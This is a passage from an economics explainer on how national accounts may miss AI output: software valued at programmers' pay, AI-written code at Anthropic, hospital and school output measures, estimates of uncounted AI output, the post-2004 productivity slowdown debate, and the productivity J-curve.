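Software that private companies write for their own use is similarly hard to measure. It is not sold, so the BEA values this investment by adding up its costs, mostly programmers' pay. Suppose a bank spends $10 million a year on programmers, then buys $1 million of AI services and gets the same software from half as many programmers. Recorded investment falls from $10 million to $6 million. Real investment should not change, because the bank gets the same software at a 40% lower price. But a price index based largely on programmers' wages will show that fall only if its adjustment for productivity is large enough.

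Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an extreme case. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the company's October filing for its stock-market listing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A national accountant can value code written by employees from their pay, but the corresponding cost of code written by Claude is the cost of computing, which may be far less than programmers would have charged for the same work.

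The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the real gain in productivity is unclear. The amount of code is a poor measure of output, because deleting a thousand needless lines may improve a program and an AI model can add a thousand at almost no cost. Multiplying the company's software investment by eight would be as wrong as assuming that it had not changed.

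Some of the missing value should appear in GDP later. If the code improves Anthropic's products, customers may buy more of them, and the extra sales count when they are final purchases or exports. Measured investment is then too low when the company writes the code, and productivity looks unexpectedly high when it uses the code. In a related example from Brookings, a firm doubles the usefulness of its own AI model by adjusting it, at no recorded cost, and the accounts show no rise in either the model's value as an asset or the services it provides.

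The same difficulty applies to any creative work that a firm uses for several years. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of advertising jingles and films that AI can produce for almost nothing. Statisticians who value these at cost will record almost no value, but valuing them at a market price is hard because there is no standard unit for comparing one song with another.

### Counting treatments and lessons

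For public services, the main remedy is to measure output directly. Statisticians can count the treatments hospitals provide or the pupils schools teach, and weight each type by its cost. If a hospital performs 1,000 operations at $2,000 each and 10,000 consultations at $100 each, its output is $3 million. If AI allows it to do the same work with fewer staff, its output stays at $3 million and its productivity rises.

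Counting activities can still mismeasure output when AI changes what the service does. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells 3,000 of the hospital's patients that they do not need a consultation. The hospital's measured output falls by $300,000, or 10%, although nobody's health has suffered. Or suppose AI helps doctors find a $200 treatment that works as well as the $2,000 operation. Replacing all 1,000 operations lowers measured output by $1.8 million if statisticians treat the two as different products, but leaves it unchanged if they treat them as the same product at a lower price.

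Coyle and Poquiz want statisticians to measure outcomes, such as whether patients recover, because they expect AI to raise the effectiveness of public services more than their volume. They say work on quality in health and education has so far concentrated on counting outputs. Outcomes are harder to use because patients also recover for reasons unrelated to the hospital. AI could also make school marks a less reliable measure, since pupils who use chatbots to write their coursework may get higher marks without learning more.

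Direct measures are also easier to apply to some services than to others. A benefits office can count claims and a school can count pupils, but defence and policy advice have no obvious unit of output, so statisticians will probably keep valuing them by their inputs. Differences in method will complicate comparisons between countries. If two governments bought the same AI tool for their benefits offices, a government that counted claims would report unchanged output, while one that measured inputs would report a fall of a quarter.

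## How much AI output could be missing from GDP growth

Suppose that uncounted AI output equals 0.5% of American GDP, or about $150 billion a year, and that it doubles in a year while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. Under the growth formula given earlier, measured growth would be too low by 0.5% × (100 − 2), or 0.49 percentage points. If the uncounted output doubled again in each of the next two years, the error would rise to about 1 point and then to 1.9 points. A small omission can matter within a few years if the output keeps growing this fast and remains uncounted.

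### Output and surplus

Nobody has measured how much AI output goes uncounted, but estimates from earlier sections can set rough limits. The table expresses each estimate as a share of a $30 trillion economy and assumes that the estimated amount doubles in a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Billions of dollars | % of GDP | Growth too low by, points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free use, priced at $20 a month | Output | 26 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
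| All American computing for answering questions | Output | 110 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| The whole of AI GDP | Output, mostly counted already | 251 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Users' gains from AI, March 2026 | Surplus | 172 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The $26 billion is a reasonable low figure for free chatbots, though probably still too high. The $110 billion is too high because much of that computing serves customers whose payments already enter GDP. It would be right only if every answer went to a free user at investors' expense. The error could reach 0.8 points only if statisticians missed the entire AI sector, including the research they already count as investment.

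The surplus figure does not belong in a calculation of missing GDP, though people often use it in one. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), an economics blog post, compares the 2024 surplus of $97 billion with American GDP and gets 0.33%, which gives a sense of scale but does not measure missing output.

Doubling every year is also a guess. The number of American users rose by 40% between 2024 and March 2026, while spending on AI computing rose by 142% in 2025.

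For AI that people pay for, the error comes from the price index. Worldwide revenue from AI software and services was about $72 billion in 2025. If American producers had made all of those sales to final buyers at home, and prices had fallen by 38.5% a year while the official index fell by 1.8%, measured real GDP growth would be too low by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Korinek and McKelvey give a much higher upper bound of 2 percentage points of GDP growth for 2024 and 4 for 2025, assuming that all the improvement in AI reaches final buyers. The bound is very sensitive to the prices used to weight AI. In 2024, AI GDP was about 0.35% of American GDP. Growth of 2,658% from that base adds 9.3 points at 2024 prices but only about 0.8 points at 2025 prices, when the same output was far cheaper. Averaging the two, as the Fisher index does, gives about 5 points, close to Korinek and McKelvey's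 4 for 2025.

### Missing hardware

The best-documented AI-related omissions from GDP involve equipment rather than AI services. In September 2025, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI had raised American output by $160 billion since 2022, or 0.7% of GDP. Official figures included only $45 billion of this, or 0.2% of GDP, according to Slashdot's *AI's Economic Boost Isn't Showing Up in US GDP, Goldman Says*. The missing 0.5% built up over nearly three years, so it would have lowered measured growth by a little under 0.2 percentage points a year.

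Fortune (2025) gives an unconvincing explanation for the gap. It says that a chip is an intermediate product, which enters GDP only when somebody buys the laptop that contains it, but the laptop's price includes the chip, and an unsold chip counts as inventory. A better explanation would be the omission Epoch AI found in how GDP statistics count Nvidia's chip designs, which it thinks lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points over a year. Goldman's estimate started from the revenue of American companies that supply AI infrastructure, so the two estimates probably overlap and should not be added together.

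Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the contribution of AI investment to GDP growth in 2025 at 0.4 percentage points as officially measured. It estimates that the true figure was 0.6 points, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis under-measures investment in IT equipment. David Mericle and a colleague at Goldman were more sceptical, concluding in August 2026 that claims of a very large AI contribution to growth were exaggerated, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026).

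### The dispute over the slowdown after 2004

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones, social networks and free online video spread during the second period, so some economists suspected that the statistics were missing output and that the slowdown wasn't real.

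Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output would have to be missing from GDP to explain the slowdown. On a conservative measure, productivity growth had slowed by 0.324 percentage points a quarter. Over 43 quarters this adds up to 15% of GDP, which is $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 per American. Unmeasured benefits would have had to grow by that much since 2004, on top of whatever people already gained from older products.

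Several facts made this implausible. Productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used more information technology. The largest estimate of what people gained from the internet, which put a generous value on their time online, came to about a third of the missing output. If the whole $2.7 trillion had come from the industries that make and service digital technology, their true productivity would have had to rise by 363% in eleven years.

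Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found substantial mismeasurement but no sign that it had worsened. If statisticians understate growth by half a percentage point both before and after 2004, the slowdown between the two periods is real. Statisticians measured the prices of computers and communications equipment somewhat less accurately after 2004, but the United States made far less of this equipment by then, so the errors had less effect on its GDP. Correcting the errors in both periods made the slowdown slightly larger. Productivity had also slowed in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, such as manufacturing and retail trade.

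An estimate based on the value of people's time implied that free digital services brought gains equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Byrne and his co-authors regarded most of this as production that households carry out with their own time, outside the market. The part that belonged in market output, mainly better internet access, added 0.01 points a year before 2004 and 0.04 points after. Counting services paid for by advertising added less than 0.01 points.

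Supporters of broader measures replied that economists should look for the benefits outside the market. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that improvements in smartphones added about 0.63 points. Byrne and colleagues had themselves accepted that market productivity might have become a less reliable guide to well-being. The estimates are substantial, but they do not show that market output was missing from GDP, and earlier inventions also brought benefits that GDP left out.

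Later work gave mismeasurement a somewhat larger role. *Why is productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2022) attributes 0.21 percentage points of the 1.61-point slowdown in US productivity growth to mismeasurement, or about 13%, and 44% to slower growth in capital per worker.

Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion about the internet. They doubt that it will hold for AI, though their argument is about the future rather than today's figures. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so the gains depended on how much time and attention people had. AI may eventually do the work by itself, and then human time would no longer limit the gains or the errors in measuring them.

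Syverson could also compare each suggested omission with a known shortfall of $2.7 trillion. The AI debate has no such figure, because the shortfall there is the difference between official growth and what people expected, and expectations vary enormously.

### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. In 2021, Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock called this pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt the technology spend time retraining staff and redesigning how they work. This is a form of investment, but statisticians do not count most of it as output.

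Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce output worth 100. It assigns ten of them to reorganise the business around AI for a year, and their work costs 10 and is worth 10. The next year all 100 work in ordinary production, and the improved firm produces 105.

| | Measured output | Uncounted investment | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
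| During reorganisation | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| Afterwards | 105 | 0 | 105 | +16.7% | +5% |

The number of workers stays the same, so productivity grows at the same rate as output. Measured growth is too low while the uncounted investment is rising and too high while it is falling. If the firm spent the same share of its effort on reorganisation every year, measured output would be too low but its growth rate would be right, as with any other omission that stays a constant share of output.

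There is some evidence of a J-curve among firms that use AI. A 2025 study by Kristina McElheran and others, cited in Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, found that American manufacturers' productivity fell in the short term after they adopted AI and grew later. The study's surveys mostly predate ChatGPT, and AI in a factory may need more reorganisation than a chatbot in an office.

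The economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, sees a similar pattern now. In an interview reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), he divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet increased their output. Most have not used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and become much more productive.

In the J-curve account, the work firms put into reorganising is production that GDP leaves out today. The extra goods and services that result are not missing from today's GDP, because they do not exist until later. The amount of missing production is unknown, because firms rarely record how much time their staff spend reorganising.

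### What the productivity figures show so far

American productivity growth has picked up, but probably too early for AI to have caused most of the increase. Productivity grew by an average of 2.6% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, more than twice the rate of the decade before the pandemic, according to Çakır Melek and Gallin's *The Future of U.S. Productivity*. In late 2023, only about 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

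In a Federal Reserve paper from November 2026, Carollo and colleagues find only small effects so far. They also attribute most of the pickup to factors that came before generative AI, but they still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. Most of their analysis dates from June, so it may miss changes in the second half of the year.

Furman estimates that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculates that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital cannot explain, has fallen in 2026. The J-curve predicts such a fall in the early years of a new technology, but productivity would also fall if firms had simply bought equipment that was not yet much use to them.

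Productivity has grown much faster in the information sector, which includes software publishing and data centres, than in the whole economy, but its recent acceleration was no larger in proportion. St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. In the whole economy it rose by 2.2%, compared with an average of 1.2%. Both grew at about 1.8 times their usual rate. The sector also employs only 1.8% of American workers.

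Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services). But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so there is little sign that AI has changed them. They suggest that gains on single tasks may not add up to gains for a whole firm. If AI helps a programmer write code faster but the firm takes just as long to test and approve it, customers don't get the software any sooner.

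### Missing output or late arrival

Michael Spence's view that AI may barely show up in the data implies that output is missing. Others think most of AI's output is still to come. They point to earlier technologies such as electricity, which American factories began to adopt in the 1890s. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee that electricity did not overtake steam until about 1920 and that the transition lasted until the 1940s. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to take five to eight years to show up in the productivity figures, though he founded an AI company and has an interest in the outcome.

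Explaining the missing gains as delayed also assumes that they will come. According to Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that very large gains for the whole economy were unlikely, given the tasks AI was then meant to perform. Today's figures would look much the same whether the gains were small or delayed.

Missing output and late arrival do make different predictions about some data.

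| Data | If output is missing | If gains have yet to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| How intensively firms use AI | Heavily, and for important work | Lightly, or mostly in trials |
| Claims, treatments or documents completed per worker | Rising where workers use AI | Little changed |
| Productivity of AI users whose output is easy to count | Rising | Little changed |
| Productivity of AI users whose output is hard to count | Flat in the official figures | Little changed |

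Most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, which favours the late-arrival explanation. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of executives that also found widespread but shallow adoption. The executives thought AI had raised their firms' productivity by more than the measured gains. They may be too optimistic, or the measures may miss improvements in products and services, so this finding fits either explanation.

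Soto and colleagues propose watching for a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI. A widening gap would suggest that AI is raising productivity. The lack of one would be weaker evidence that it isn't, because the most exposed industries include finance and business services, where output is hard to measure and statisticians could miss a real improvement.

A better test would separate industries by how well statisticians measure their output, as Byrne and colleagues did for the internet. If measured productivity rises among manufacturers that use AI heavily but not among banks that use it just as heavily, missing output becomes a more plausible explanation. If it rises in neither group, the gains probably have not arrived.

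One of Syverson's other tests would not work for free chatbots. He compared GDP with gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and other incomes and should in principle give the same total. Income had exceeded GDP since 2004, as one might expect if firms were paying workers to make things they gave away, but the gap had opened in 1998, before the slowdown, and came from high profits rather than wages. When investors pay for free AI, however, the company's loss lowers total income by as much as giving the service away lowers recorded output. In the factory example, income and GDP both stay at 66, so comparing them would not detect the missing output.

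The test that separates industries requires figures on each industry's AI spending. The Census Bureau planned to ask firms about this in the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. By mid-2026 it had published only the 2023 results, so at that pace the 2025 results would not be available until about 2028. They would cover what firms paid for AI but not the time staff spent learning to use it.
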